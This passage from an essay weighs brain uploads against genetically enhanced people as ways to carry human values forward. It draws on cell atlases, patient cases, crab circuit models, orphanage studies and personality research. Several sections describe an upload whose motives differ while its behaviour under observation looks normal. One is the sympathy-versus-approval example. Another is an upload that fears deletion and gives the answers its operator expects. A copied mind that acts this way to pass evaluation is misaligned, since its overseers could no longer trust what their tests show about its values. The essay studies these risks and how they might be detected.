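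Two cell atlases published in 2023 mostly support Benson-Tilsen. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the adult human brain into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and found high diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted mouse brain cells into about 5,300 clusters. They found more types in the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, than in the upper part, which includes the cortex. But the types in the lower part were more alike, so one good model might serve for several of them.

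Benson-Tilsen's claim fits the basal ganglia less well. In rodents, about 95% of the neurons in the striatum, their main input region, belong to two similar types. The claim is therefore better supported for the hypothalamus and brainstem than for all the structures that matter for values. Gene activity is only a rough guide to how hard a cell is to model, since two clusters may behave alike and one cluster may behave in several ways.

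Small groups of neurons below the cortex can have a large effect on motivation. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Scott Sternson and colleagues used light to activate about 800 hunger-related neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, which began eating voraciously within minutes. Those 800 are about one in 90,000 of the neurons in a mouse's brain. If engineers judged a brain model by the percentage of neurons it predicted correctly, the model could get all 800 wrong without a noticeable change in its score.

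Human brains have a similar imbalance. A widely used count from 2009 found about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The rest of the brain, including the hypothalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem, had about 0.7 billion, or under 1% of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, so a model of a human brain could qualify without a hypothalamus.

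One reason to be more optimistic about these regions is that hunger, fear and the comfort of being held work in broadly similar ways in everyone, so researchers can study the cells involved in donated brains and in animals. If they built a good general model, an upload that used it might have normal human drives even if the scan missed some of Maria's own. Its drives would probably fall within the human range, but it might be hungrier or more easily frightened than she was.

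Benson-Tilsen also says that scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron in under a second, but that no one knows much about processes that take more than five seconds. This understates what biologists know. Eric Kandel shared a Nobel Prize in 2000 partly for showing how lasting memories in sea slugs depend on gene activity and new proteins. But the claim fairly describes brain models. The model trained on 284 worms predicts neural activity for only about 20 seconds, while a worm lives for about two weeks. Slow recordings and missing information about what the worms sensed may partly explain this limit. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that most models still leave out neuromodulation, much of which is slow.

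Slow brain processes matter more for motives than for most abilities. A person can add up a bill in a few seconds, but gets hungry over hours and may grieve for years. An upload that reproduced the fast processes accurately but not the slow ones could do accounts perfectly and still stop caring about a friend's death within hours.

### Patients whose motives change while their abilities survive

The claim that emulation is more or less all-or-nothing is true only if errors that change an upload's motives also damage its abilities. Medicine provides several counterexamples.

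Dopamine agonists, drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine, can make a previously careful person gamble away their savings at doses of a few milligrams a day. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients for a study published in 2010. Among those taking agonists, 17.1% had an impulse-control disorder (compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour), compared with 6.9% of the other patients. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients for up to five years and reported in 2018 that about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed such a disorder, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

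The drugs are probably responsible, because people with newly diagnosed, untreated Parkinson's don't seem to have these disorders more often than other people, and in the French study the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. Many patients can still hide what they are doing from their families. A model that made dopamine receptors slightly too sensitive might do something similar to an upload. Many patients on the drugs are unaffected, so the same error might ruin one person's upload and leave another's almost unchanged. Testing a few uploads therefore wouldn't show that the model was safe for everyone.

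In the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, people may lose sympathy for others and act on impulse while their memory is still fairly good. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues found in 2015 that 37% of 171 patients with this form had committed crimes that began during their illness, compared with 8% of 545 patients with Alzheimer's disease. People with frontotemporal dementia can still know right from wrong when they care less about it. In a 2005 study, Mario Mendez and colleagues found that these patients still knew moral rules, but were more willing than other people to say they would push a man off a bridge to save five others. An upload with a similar fault could pass a test of moral knowledge even though it had lost the person's concern for others.

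The disease also shows that sympathy could depend on a rare type of cell. William Seeley and colleagues (2006) counted von Economo neurons, large cells found in only a few parts of the cortex, in the brains of people who had died with frontotemporal dementia. They found 74% fewer than in healthy brains, but only minor losses among neighbouring neurons. The disease damages much else, so this doesn't prove that losing these cells causes the loss of sympathy, but it would still be unwise to model them as ordinary neurons.

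Deep brain stimulation is the cleanest comparison because doctors can turn it off. They implant electrodes that send small electrical pulses to a chosen region. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who received stimulation near the brain's reward circuits for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but with the stimulation he wanted to hear only Johnny Cash. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs, though his wiring and memories were the same throughout.

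A single patient's taste in music is a minor matter, and many people who receive stimulation notice no change in what they care about, but controlled experiments also show that stimulation can change how people choose. People usually slow down when choosing between two similarly good options. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2007 that Parkinson's patients sped up when their stimulators were on. A person who speeds up on such choices may behave quite differently even if her aims are the same.

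These patients show that a person's motives can change while their abilities remain, so a competent upload with altered motives is a realistic possibility. Their cases do not show how often modelling errors would have this effect.

### Many settings, one rhythm

Research on crabs and lobsters shows why it is risky to adjust an upload's unknown settings until it behaves properly.

In a small circuit near a crab's stomach, three groups of neurons fire in turn, over and over, to move and filter food. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 versions, or 2.2%, produced a rhythm like the one in real animals. Some of these had strong synapses where others had weak ones, yet their rhythms were almost indistinguishable. Healthy crabs can also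 differ two- to fourfold in the activity of their genes for particular ion channels.

The differences can show when something disturbs the circuit. Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues reported in 2012 that circuits from different crabs all sped up but kept a normal rhythm as the temperature rose from 7 to 23°C. Above 23°C, they broke down in different ways in different animals, and recovered when cooled. In another experiment, Marder's group connected living crab neurons through artificial synapses of varying strength and added serotonin. Most of these circuits responded similarly, but a few responded abnormally.

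Something similar could happen with kindness. Suppose that how much Maria helps people is the sum of two drives, with sympathy contributing 3 units and a wish for approval contributing 1. Engineers tuning her upload accidentally reverse these amounts. The total is still 4, so in company the upload is as helpful as Maria was, and her family could talk to it every day for a month and agree that it seems right. But when nobody is watching and approval is impossible, Maria would help with a strength of 3 and her upload with a strength of 1.

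More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two versions always behave alike in company. A brain also has far more settings than anyone could test. If 1,000 unknown settings affect behaviour, engineers might make 200 measurements, each of which depends on a weighted sum of the settings. At least 800 independent combinations of settings could then change without affecting any of the measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that researchers also need to disturb the circuit deliberately. They would have to do this before the scan, because the scan would destroy the living brain, and volunteers would tolerate only a limited amount of it.

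If very different circuits can do the same job, as they do in the crabs, an upload may not need to match every setting to keep a person's motives. Maria's own synapses and proteins change all the time, and she remains recognisably herself. But evolution shaped the processes that build a living crab's circuit so that it copes with warmer or colder seas, whereas an upload's settings would have passed only the tests that engineers thought of.

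### Copying abilities without drives

Engineers might also deliberately leave out a person's drives and copy only her abilities. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain that researchers have mapped at the level of synapses come from the cortex, which contributes a great deal to language and planning. A company with a working model of a lawyer's cortex might see no reason to spend ten more years modeling her hypothalamus.

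In 1984 Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. The patients did almost nothing when left alone but became active again when someone prompted them, and their intellectual abilities were normal. A partial emulation with a similar deficit might answer legal questions all day and never ask to stop. It would have no cruel motives, but it might help a client commit fraud as readily as it helped an honest one, however well it knew the law.

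Such an emulation would be of little use for a long project without supervision, so engineers would probably give it drives they had designed, perhaps a reward whenever a customer was satisfied. It would then use the lawyer's knowledge of how people think, including how to persuade them, to act on motives she never had. Making sure those motives were safe would be much the same problem as aligning an AI. Benson-Tilsen, like Shulman, warns that partial success at emulation could be a major advance towards AGI.

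If a partial emulation keeps what a person has learned but lacks their drives, the loss may be hard to notice at first. Much of Maria's fondness for her brother may be stored in synapses that strengthened over forty years, and a good scan might capture them. Suppose that each phone call with him moves her fondness 0.1% of the way towards the pleasure the call gives her, and that without her old drives the calls give her no pleasure. She would still have more than 99% of her fondness after a week of daily calls, but only about 37% after 1,000 calls.

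## Growing up enhanced and living as an upload

A person's values depend on the care they receive as a child as well as on their genes and brain structure, and an adult's wishes change with hunger, tiredness and company. An enhanced child would have an ordinary body but might have a strange upbringing, whereas an upload would remember an ordinary upbringing but have a simulated body or none.

### What happens without a family

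The best evidence about upbringing comes from Romania, where many babies born in the 1980s and 1990s grew up in institutions. A few staff looked after many children and had little time to comfort or play with each one. These children were not genetically enhanced, so their lives show what a very bad upbringing can do to ordinary children.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. Researchers randomly divided 136 children, about 21 months old on average, into two equal groups, then found foster families for one group and left the other in the usual care. Because chance decided who got a family, genes are an unlikely explanation for later differences between the groups. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines nearly 20 years of results.

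The English and Romanian Adoptees study wasn't randomised, but it followed people further into adulthood. It compared 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s with 52 children adopted within Britain. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future in the study of mental*, hardly any children left the institutions before the government fell in 1989, so a long stay didn't usually mean that something was already wrong with a child. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues followed the adoptees to ages 22 to 25 (*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, 2017).

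| Outcome | Effect of foster care in Bucharest, up to age 18 | Adoptees who spent over six months in institutions, compared with British adoptees |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seeking or accepting comfort | 0.61 SDs lower | Not measured |
| Overfamiliarity with strangers | 0.35 SDs lower | Still higher in their twenties |
| Anxiety and low mood | 0.22 SDs lower | Similar at 6, much higher in their twenties |
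| Inattention and overactivity | No clear effect | Still higher in their twenties |
| Bad conduct | No clear effect until adolescence | Higher according to parents, but not according to the adoptees |
| Intelligence | 0.39 SDs higher | More low IQs in childhood, but not in their twenties |

The Bucharest figures probably understate how much a family helps, because all but 13 of the children in the comparison group had also joined families by age 18. Adoptees who left within six months did about as well as the British children. Of those who stayed longer, a fifth had none of the problems studied at any age, but 36% were unemployed as young adults, compared with 14% of the British adoptees. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* that 28 of the adoptees had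 marked autistic features in childhood, along with an unusual readiness to approach people. These features mostly persisted, although the adoptive families were generally stable and well off.

None of these outcomes is quite the same as concern for others. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, came closer by measuring callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and empathy, when the Bucharest children were 12. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, review this and similar work. The Bucharest children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits on average than children raised by their own parents. The two randomised groups' average scores didn't differ significantly, but children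 in usual care were 7.2 times as likely as those in foster care to score above a high cut-off. Few children can have scored that high, so the ratio is very imprecise. In boys, the benefit of foster care seemed to depend on how the foster parent responded when the boy was upset, rather than on the parent's warmth. Among the adoptees, those who had stayed longer in an institution weren't significantly more callous.

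An ordinary genome therefore isn't enough to give a child ordinary social motives, though concern for others may survive neglect better than trust or a normal wariness of strangers. The adoptees' intelligence recovered, but many of their social difficulties persisted. A clinic that followed up enhanced children only with intelligence tests could miss the same kind of harm.

This evidence applies most directly to mass production, such as the project Millidge imagines, which would create ten million enhanced children a year. The Bucharest researchers recruited 56 foster families for 68 children, and at that ratio the project would need about eight million new families every year. Hiring staff to care for the children in shifts instead would amount to institutional care.

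A couple who choose one embryo out of ten presumably want to bring up the child themselves. Twin studies generally find that, among ordinary homes, growing up together makes siblings only slightly more alike in personality as adults. Upbringing affects beliefs more, at least for a while. In a 2005 study of adult male twins by Laura Koenig and colleagues, shared upbringing accounted for about 56% of the variation in how religious the men remembered being as children, but only 18% of the variation in how religious they were as adults. An enhanced girl with eccentric but affectionate parents would therefore probably have an ordinary temperament, and might later drop her parents' beliefs, as many children do.

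### Whether an enhanced child would have a normal childhood

There is one partial precedent for children whose parents chose their genes for intelligence. In 1980 Robert Graham, a California businessman, opened a sperm bank that at first sought donations from Nobel prizewinners. Women had more than 200 children using its donors' sperm before it closed in 1999. The best known was Doron Blake, whose test scores reporters wrote about when he was small. He grew up to study religion and become a teacher, and told journalists that a high IQ doesn't make a person good or happy. One person's case is weak evidence, but the values he described sound familiar.

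An unusual conception doesn't seem to harm children much by itself. Susan Golombok and colleagues followed 65 British families who had used a surrogate or donated eggs or sperm. They reported in 2023 that at 20 the children were as well adjusted as those in 52 families who had conceived without help.

Parents' expectations may matter more. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following more than a thousand Californian children with very high IQs. Carole and Charles Holahan found in 1999 that participants who learned younger that they were in the study were less likely to feel in midlife that they had lived up to their abilities, and had lower well-being at 80. Parents of enhanced children might easily expect too much. If selection adds 7 IQ points on average and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, about one selected child in three will still score lower than an unselected brother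 or sister.

With much larger gains, a child might have trouble finding friends of similar ability. In a city with 10,000 births a year, only about four unenhanced children in each year group would have an IQ of 150 or more. Miraca Gross followed 60 Australians who had childhood IQs of at least 160. She reported in 2006 that most of those who had skipped at least two grades were satisfied with their lives and had good relationships, while many who had skipped one or none had serious difficulty making friends.

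Schools may have moved up the children who were already socially confident, though, and larger studies are less worrying. In 2021 Brian Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow examined 1,636 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. How far they had moved ahead at school was unrelated to their psychological well-being some 35 years later. Friends would also be easier to find as enhancement spread. If enhancement gave 1% of the children in the same city an average IQ of 150, each year group would have about 50 more children at or above that level.

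In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists other ways society might fail enhanced people. Adults might not understand what these people are doing, notice when they are overconfident, or offer them sympathy and a suitable place in the world. Authorities might be unable to punish them. If people persecuted them, they might become selfish, nihilistic or reckless. Their parents might be unusually willing to break with convention and press them into a cause.

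How serious these problems are depends on the size of the gain and who knows about it. A girl with 7 extra IQ points would be unremarkable in most classrooms, and her neighbours could hardly persecute her unless somebody told them about the embryo test. Someone seven standard deviations above the mean could not pass as ordinary. The public knows the first gene-edited babies, twins born in China in 2018, only by pseudonyms, but it would be very hard to protect the privacy of a child who was ready for university at eight.

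Such a girl might also have less reason to trust the people meant to teach her right from wrong. If her parents show her off, her classmates fear her and her teachers keep making mistakes she notices, she may stop taking their moral advice seriously too. The studies of gifted children don't test this directly. Most of those children also had parents who hadn't chosen them for their intelligence, and nobody blamed them for having an unfair advantage.

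### A mind that used to have a body

Maria's upload would keep the effects that her childhood and her body had on her brain before the scan. A mind may be able to keep human values without a body, even if it needs one to develop them.

Some human motives, such as sympathy, seem to develop even without the sensations one would expect them to need. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had never been able to feel pain. Without emotional cues, they tended to underestimate how much an injury would hurt, but they recognised pain in faces about as well as other people. An upload who remembered feeling pain ought to find sympathy at least as easy as they do.

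Some motives also depend on the body's current state, including hormones other than testosterone. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In a nine-week trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 people with alcohol problems took either semaglutide or a placebo, and those on semaglutide craved alcohol less. An upload's simulated gut could therefore affect other desires as well as its appetite for food.

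Emotions might depend on the body too. The psychologist William James argued in the 1880s that fear consists largely of feeling one's heart pound and one's muscles tense. If he was right, an upload without a heart or muscles would be less afraid, and perhaps less ashamed or angry. Spinal injuries provide a partial test, because they cut off much of the feeling from the body. In 1966 George Hohmann, who had such an injury himself, interviewed 25 injured men. They described weaker anger and fear than before, especially if the injury was high on the spine, but they may not have remembered accurately how angry they used to get. Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found in 1988 that people with spinal injuries still had intense emotions, and many reported stronger fear than before the injury. Feeling from the body may therefore add to emotion without being essential to it.

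People with locked-in syndrome are awake and can think but are almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by moving their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in 2011. Of the 65 people whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those locked in for longer tended to be happier, and 7% wanted euthanasia. These results suggest that people can adapt to losing almost all movement, although the most miserable patients may not have replied, and the survey measured happiness, not values.

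Having a spinal injury or locked-in syndrome isn't much like having no body. People with spinal injuries still have hormones in their blood, and the vagus nerve, which doesn't pass through the spinal cord, carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain. Locked-in patients can usually still feel someone holding their hand, and they get hungry and tired. An upload might have none of this unless engineers simulated it.

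A brain that suddenly received no signals from a body would probably find it unpleasant. Most people who lose an arm or leg go on feeling it, often painfully, and an upload might feel its whole body in that way. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid male students to lie in a small room with goggles that let in only blurred light, cuffs over their hands and a constant hum. Many left after two or three days, and some had hallucinations. The students also listened to recordings that argued for the existence of ghosts and other psychic phenomena, and their opinions shifted more than those of students who heard the recordings in normal conditions. An upload cut off from its senses might therefore be unusually easy to persuade, which is dangerous if only its operator can talk to it.

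The obvious solution is a simulated body, but someone has to decide how realistic to make it. Engineers could give Maria's upload a stomach that never gets empty and a back that never aches. Most people would gladly accept that, and losing backache is hardly a loss of human values. But she might become less patient with people who get hungry and tired, especially if she worked with them every day. An enhanced child wouldn't face this problem, because her body would still need food and sleep.

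### Running fast and being alone

An upload who ran much faster than a human brain would find ordinary people maddeningly slow. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed, a sentence that took her brother five seconds to say would seem to her to last nearly an hour and a half. A weekend in which nobody called would feel like five and a half years. Even if he still loved her, they probably couldn't stay close unless she slowed down to talk to him.

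People begin to want company quickly. In 2020 Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues kept 40 adults alone for ten hours on one day and without food for ten hours on another. A part of the midbrain involved in craving responded more strongly to pictures of people socialising after the isolation, and to pictures of food after the fasting. An accurate upload would presumably crave company too, so loneliness would be a sign that some of its human motives had survived. An upload that was perfectly content to be alone for years might have lost some of those motives.

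Studies of prisoners give some idea of what long isolation does, though they disagree about how bad it is. A 2020 meta-analysis by Mimosa Luigi and colleagues found that prisoners in solitary confinement had worse psychological symptoms than other prisoners, by about 0.45 standard deviations. But in Colorado, Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed prisoners for a year and found that most of those in isolation didn't get worse. Critics questioned whether the comparison group's conditions were different enough from isolation. Prisons put violent and mentally ill people in isolation more often, so some of the difference in other studies may have existed before they were isolated.

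Polar researchers are healthier and choose to go, but their isolation is less complete. Alexander Stahn and colleagues (2019) studied nine people who spent 14 months at an Antarctic station. Part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, shrank in most of them. The monotonous environment may have contributed as much as the lack of company.

Unlike an upload running at high speed, the people in these studies experienced time at the same rate as their friends, and nearly all could expect to go home. Most of the studies also measured symptoms or brain size, so they provide little evidence about whether isolation makes people less kind. They are still a good reason not to leave an upload alone for years and assume that its character will stay the same. An enhanced child might be lonely, but she would not experience five years in a single weekend, as a fast upload could.

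An upload would also know that its operator could copy or delete it. Some psychologists have argued that reminders of death make people cling to their beliefs and reject outsiders, but when many laboratories repeated one of the best-known experiments, they found no reliable effect. The operator's power to delete the upload may matter more than thoughts of death. If Maria's upload believes refusing an order will get it deleted, it may do things she would have found shameful. Its values might be unchanged, as a hostage's can be, but people who obey for long enough sometimes start to believe they were right to. An operator who wanted to know what the upload cared about would have to give up some of that power, or at least convince the upload that honest answers were safe.

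### Hanson's crowded city

Robin Hanson expects uploads to have far better lives than this. In *The Age of Em* (2016), most of them have attractive simulated bodies and live and work in simulated surroundings. They never need to be cold, ill, hungry or in pain. They have colleagues, lovers and close friends, and can keep a successful team together by copying all its members at once. A typical upload runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, but spends most of its time with others that run at the same speed.

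If Hanson is right, neither embodiment nor loneliness need be a serious problem. But his picture depends on several assumptions, including that a pleasant virtual world takes little computing power compared with running a brain. This is plausible for sights and sounds, which computers already produce convincingly, but a virtual body that gives the brain all the signals it needs could be much harder to build.

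He also assumes that there are many uploads. The first upload might be alone, or might share a computer with a few copies of itself. Even in a large population, friends running at the same speed would need to live near each other. A signal takes at least 56 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from London to New York and back, which would feel like nearly a minute to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson expects fast uploads to crowd into dense cities partly for this reason.

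Hanson expects employers to make copies of uploads that work for a few hours and then end or retire. He thinks most uploads would accept this, and might regard ending such a copy as something like forgetting part of a day. Because of competition, uploads who couldn't bear it would get less work and be copied less, so the population would come to consist mainly of people who didn't mind. This could produce a stable society even if 99 out of 100 ordinary people, possibly including Maria, would be miserable as uploads.

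Uploads selected in this way might be cheerful and fond of one another but unusually hard-working and relaxed about death. They would have few children, because employers could copy skilled adults instead. Most could remember being looked after as children but would rarely look after a child themselves.

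## Later changes in values, and whether they can be noticed and undone

An upload that matches Maria perfectly on its first day may not match her for long. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. An enhanced population can drift too, but its genes change only once a generation, while an operator can change an upload in an afternoon.

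### Edits that make an upload more able

An accurate upload is only as clever as the person it came from, so its operator will be tempted to improve it. Shulman suggests that engineers could alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the upload impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive. Operators who are willing to delete the failures can run a great many of them.

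Hanson doubts that this would achieve much, because random changes usually damage a brain and nobody understands brains well enough to choose good ones. Critics point out that some patients function well after surgeons remove half of their brain. They may be right that abilities can survive large changes, but that makes the danger to values greater, because an upload could keep its abilities after its motives had changed, like the Parkinson's patients who took to gambling.

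An edit can also change what an upload does without changing how much it loves anyone. Suppose Maria, an upload, gets 10 units of pleasure from an hour with her brother and 4 from an hour of paperwork. Engineers who want a more diligent worker triple her pleasure from paperwork, to 12. She loves her brother as much as before, but she now prefers doing paperwork to spending time with him.

### Repeated selection among altered copies

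Engineers can use an edit to an uploaded mind without understanding how it works. They can make many altered copies, test them all, keep the best and repeat the process with copies of that one. According to a forum analysis of how people might build superintelligence from uploads, this would probably work, but would probably cause a lot of value drift if anyone did it carelessly.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the drift could build up. Suppose each round produces 1,000 copies with random edits that typically raise or lower concern for others by 0.1 SDs, and the engineers keep the copy whose ability improved most. If the effects on ability and concern are unrelated, concern changes at random and will typically be about 1 SD from where it started after 100 rounds. If the two effects have a correlation of −0.2, the selected copy loses about 0.065 SDs of concern per round on average,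 or 6.5 SDs over 100 rounds, for the same reason that selecting embryos for one trait also shifts correlated traits. If the copies run at 1,000 times human speed and each round takes a month of testing as they experience it, 100 rounds would take about three days.

The forum analysis suggests two ways to limit the damage. One is to leave long gaps between rounds so that the improved uploads can work out how to prevent further drift. The other is to stop early, while the uploads are only somewhat smarter than people, and have them work on safe AI instead. Stopping early seems safer because, in the example, an upload that starts designing safeguards at round 50 has already lost more than 3 SDs of concern, and its safeguards would protect the values it has by then.

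Both methods require everyone who can modify uploads to show restraint, which Shulman thinks competition would make difficult. If an edit raises productivity but carries some risk of insanity or altered values, operators who refuse it may lose their business to those who accept it. Countries would face the same pressure, since he thinks an economy of uploads might double within weeks. He warns that earlier humans and uploads might consider the eventual population "utterly devoid of value". The forum analysis therefore favours strict regulation or a monopoly over open access, though it notes that people who worry more about bad actors than about accidents may disagree.

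The people involved may not be the most careful either. The first volunteers may like risk, and anyone who lets engineers experiment on copies of their own mind must also be willing to create many psychologically broken copies. However, engineers can measure an upload's intelligence only by giving it time to attempt hard problems, and unmodified uploads running at the same speed would have that time to watch what was happening.

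### Centuries of experience

Even an upload that nobody edits will change as it learns. People do too, and by more than most of them think. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running studies with 166,971 participants in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. On average, people were 0.22 SDs more agreeable at 90 than at 15, and 0.78 SDs less extraverted. Average agreeableness also rose and fell between those ages. Its yearly changes add up to 1.48 SDs when increases and decreases are both counted as positive, although errors in the yearly estimates inflate this total.

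Averages don't show how much individuals change relative to one another. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, followed up some of the 1,208 Scottish children whose teachers had rated them at 14 on qualities such as conscientiousness and perseverance. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same qualities and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Their overall dependability scores at 14 and 77 were not significantly correlated. This doesn't mean they had all become different people, because teachers and spouses see different sides of someone and each quality had only one question. A more complex analysis also found that moodiness was partly stable.

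At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would live through those 75 years in 27 days. After a year it would be 1,000 years older, and no study of people can predict what it would be like. If extraversion kept falling at the rate Wright and colleagues found, it would drop by about 10 SDs, so the extrapolation is hardly meaningful. Some of the changes in people probably come from ageing bodies, careers, children and retirement, which an upload might not have. It would also have to cope with other things, including more memories than any human brain has ever held.

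Operators could prevent such changes by not letting any copy of an upload live long. In Shulman's proposal, each copy works for a short time and then agrees to be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that this would be expensive, because copies doing different jobs learn different things and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He also thinks that evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as they can be without giving up much else, so making uploads more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

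The method also has a moral drawback. A copy that realises it has treated a client badly, and is gone within the hour, can't become a better person. The method would preserve Maria's motives, but her copies couldn't revise them the way humans do.

### Enhanced parents and their children

Enhanced people who have children can select embryos again. Suppose each generation gains 7 IQ points and intelligence has a genetic correlation of −0.2 with concern for others. With the heritabilities used earlier, concern falls by about 0.08 SDs per generation, which no family would notice. After ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, it would have fallen by more than 0.8 SDs. The change would be slower if enhanced people often had children with unenhanced people, because those children would inherit, on average, only half of the enhanced parent's genetic gain.

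Once enhanced people become parents, they decide what to select for next. The first parents to use enhancement might accept a slightly smaller gain in intelligence to keep their child's concern for others at the ordinary level. Their grandchildren, who care a little less about others and know nobody who is different, might not make that trade. This could speed up the drift in values. But people who grew up enhanced know what it is like and may decide that their parents chose badly, which could slow or reverse the drift.

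Meanwhile the culture would be changing for everyone. *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (Konrath et al., 2011) combined 72 samples, totalling 13,737 students, who answered the same empathy questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Of the four things the questionnaire measures, empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble) fell the most. *Psycho kids today*, a sceptical look at the paper, puts the fall at about 10%, from 3.9 points to 3.5. If students' scores have an SD of 0.7 points (an illustrative figure), that is nearly 0.6 SDs in about one generation, seven times the genetic change in the example.

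Konrath (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, found that empathic concern had risen again since 2009, and Scientific American reports that 2007 was the lowest year. In China, empathy fell over much of the same period, according to *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, which covers 2009 to 2019. Genes can't explain changes this fast. These students all described themselves, so some of the change may be in how people like to describe themselves, but the studies suggest that culture can lower concern for others and raise it again within a lifetime. A genetic change that is the same in every generation wouldn't reverse in this way.

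### Testing for a change

A person's answers to a personality test vary even if the person hasn't changed. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 people the same questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The questionnaire measures six broad traits and 25 narrower ones, including altruism. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* retested people after five or six weeks, and *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* retested 244 medical students after about six years.

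In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. The last column gives the SD of the difference between a person's two scores, calculated as √(2 × (1 − correlation)).

| What researchers measured | Time between tests | Correlation | Typical gap between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six broad traits (median) | 13 days | 0.88 | 0.49 SDs |
| Altruism | 13 days | 0.75 | 0.71 SDs |
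| Agreeableness | 5–6 weeks | 0.69 | 0.78 SDs |
| Agreeableness in medical students | About 6 years | 0.50 | 1.00 SDs, after allowing for an average rise of 0.72 |

Traits related to concern for others are among the harder ones to measure. If Maria took an altruism test before her scan and her upload took it afterwards, a difference of 1 SD would not be surprising even if the upload were perfect. Her upload could retake the test any number of times, but Maria couldn't retake it after her death. To give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 SDs, she would have to take it about 50 times before the scan, assuming that she didn't get bored or remember her answers.

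Later changes in an upload's values are much easier to detect than the fidelity error it began with, because the operator can compare two versions of the upload. The operator can start copies from the saved first version and from the current one, give each copy a different ordinary day so that they aren't all in the same mood, and test them. About 100 tests of each version would be enough to detect the same 0.2 SD difference.

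Somebody can also wake the saved, earlier Maria and ask whether she endorses the change. She might object to something she would have accepted if she had lived through the same years, but nobody can consult an enhanced person's great-grandmother in this way.

Asking more test questions doesn't help if an upload of Maria fears deletion and gives the answers she would have given. Other people's opinions help only a little. In data that Henry and colleagues used, students' ratings of their own altruism correlated at 0.36 with ratings by people who knew them. Shulman proposes instead putting copies of the upload in staged situations. A copy started from a state saved before an earlier test doesn't remember that test, so the same temptation can seem new every time.

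Researchers can't do any of this with an enhanced child, so they would have to compare groups. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 SDs in average concern, they would need about 390 people in each group with a perfect measure, and about 520 with one as unreliable as the altruism test.

They would also have to wait some 20 years to see adult character. Testing young children would be quicker, but childhood ratings can be a poor guide to adult character. Harris and colleagues describe a study of Hawaiian schoolchildren in which teachers' ratings of agreeableness correlated at only 0.08 with the same people's own answers about 40 years later, and at 0.19 with interviewers' ratings of them as adults. If clinics carried on as usual during the wait, 19 more yearly cohorts would be born by the time the first turned 20.

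If researchers compared each generation only with its parents, they could easily miss a slow change. Detecting a fall of 0.08 SDs in one generation takes more than 2,000 people in each group, while detecting the total fall after ten generations takes about 25. But few people would trust a comparison with questionnaires from 250 years earlier, given how much American students changed in 30 years. The best comparison would be with unselected people of the same age, if any remained. Even that would miss a change that enhanced people had spread to unselected people through the culture.

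### Restoring an earlier copy

An operator who finds that an upload's values have changed for the worse can pause it, delete the changed version and restart from an earlier copy. This works only if someone notices the change while a copy from before it still exists. If an operator keeps copies for 30 days and a slow change takes 90 days to notice, every remaining copy will already be affected. A fault in the original scan can't be undone this way, because every copy contains it.

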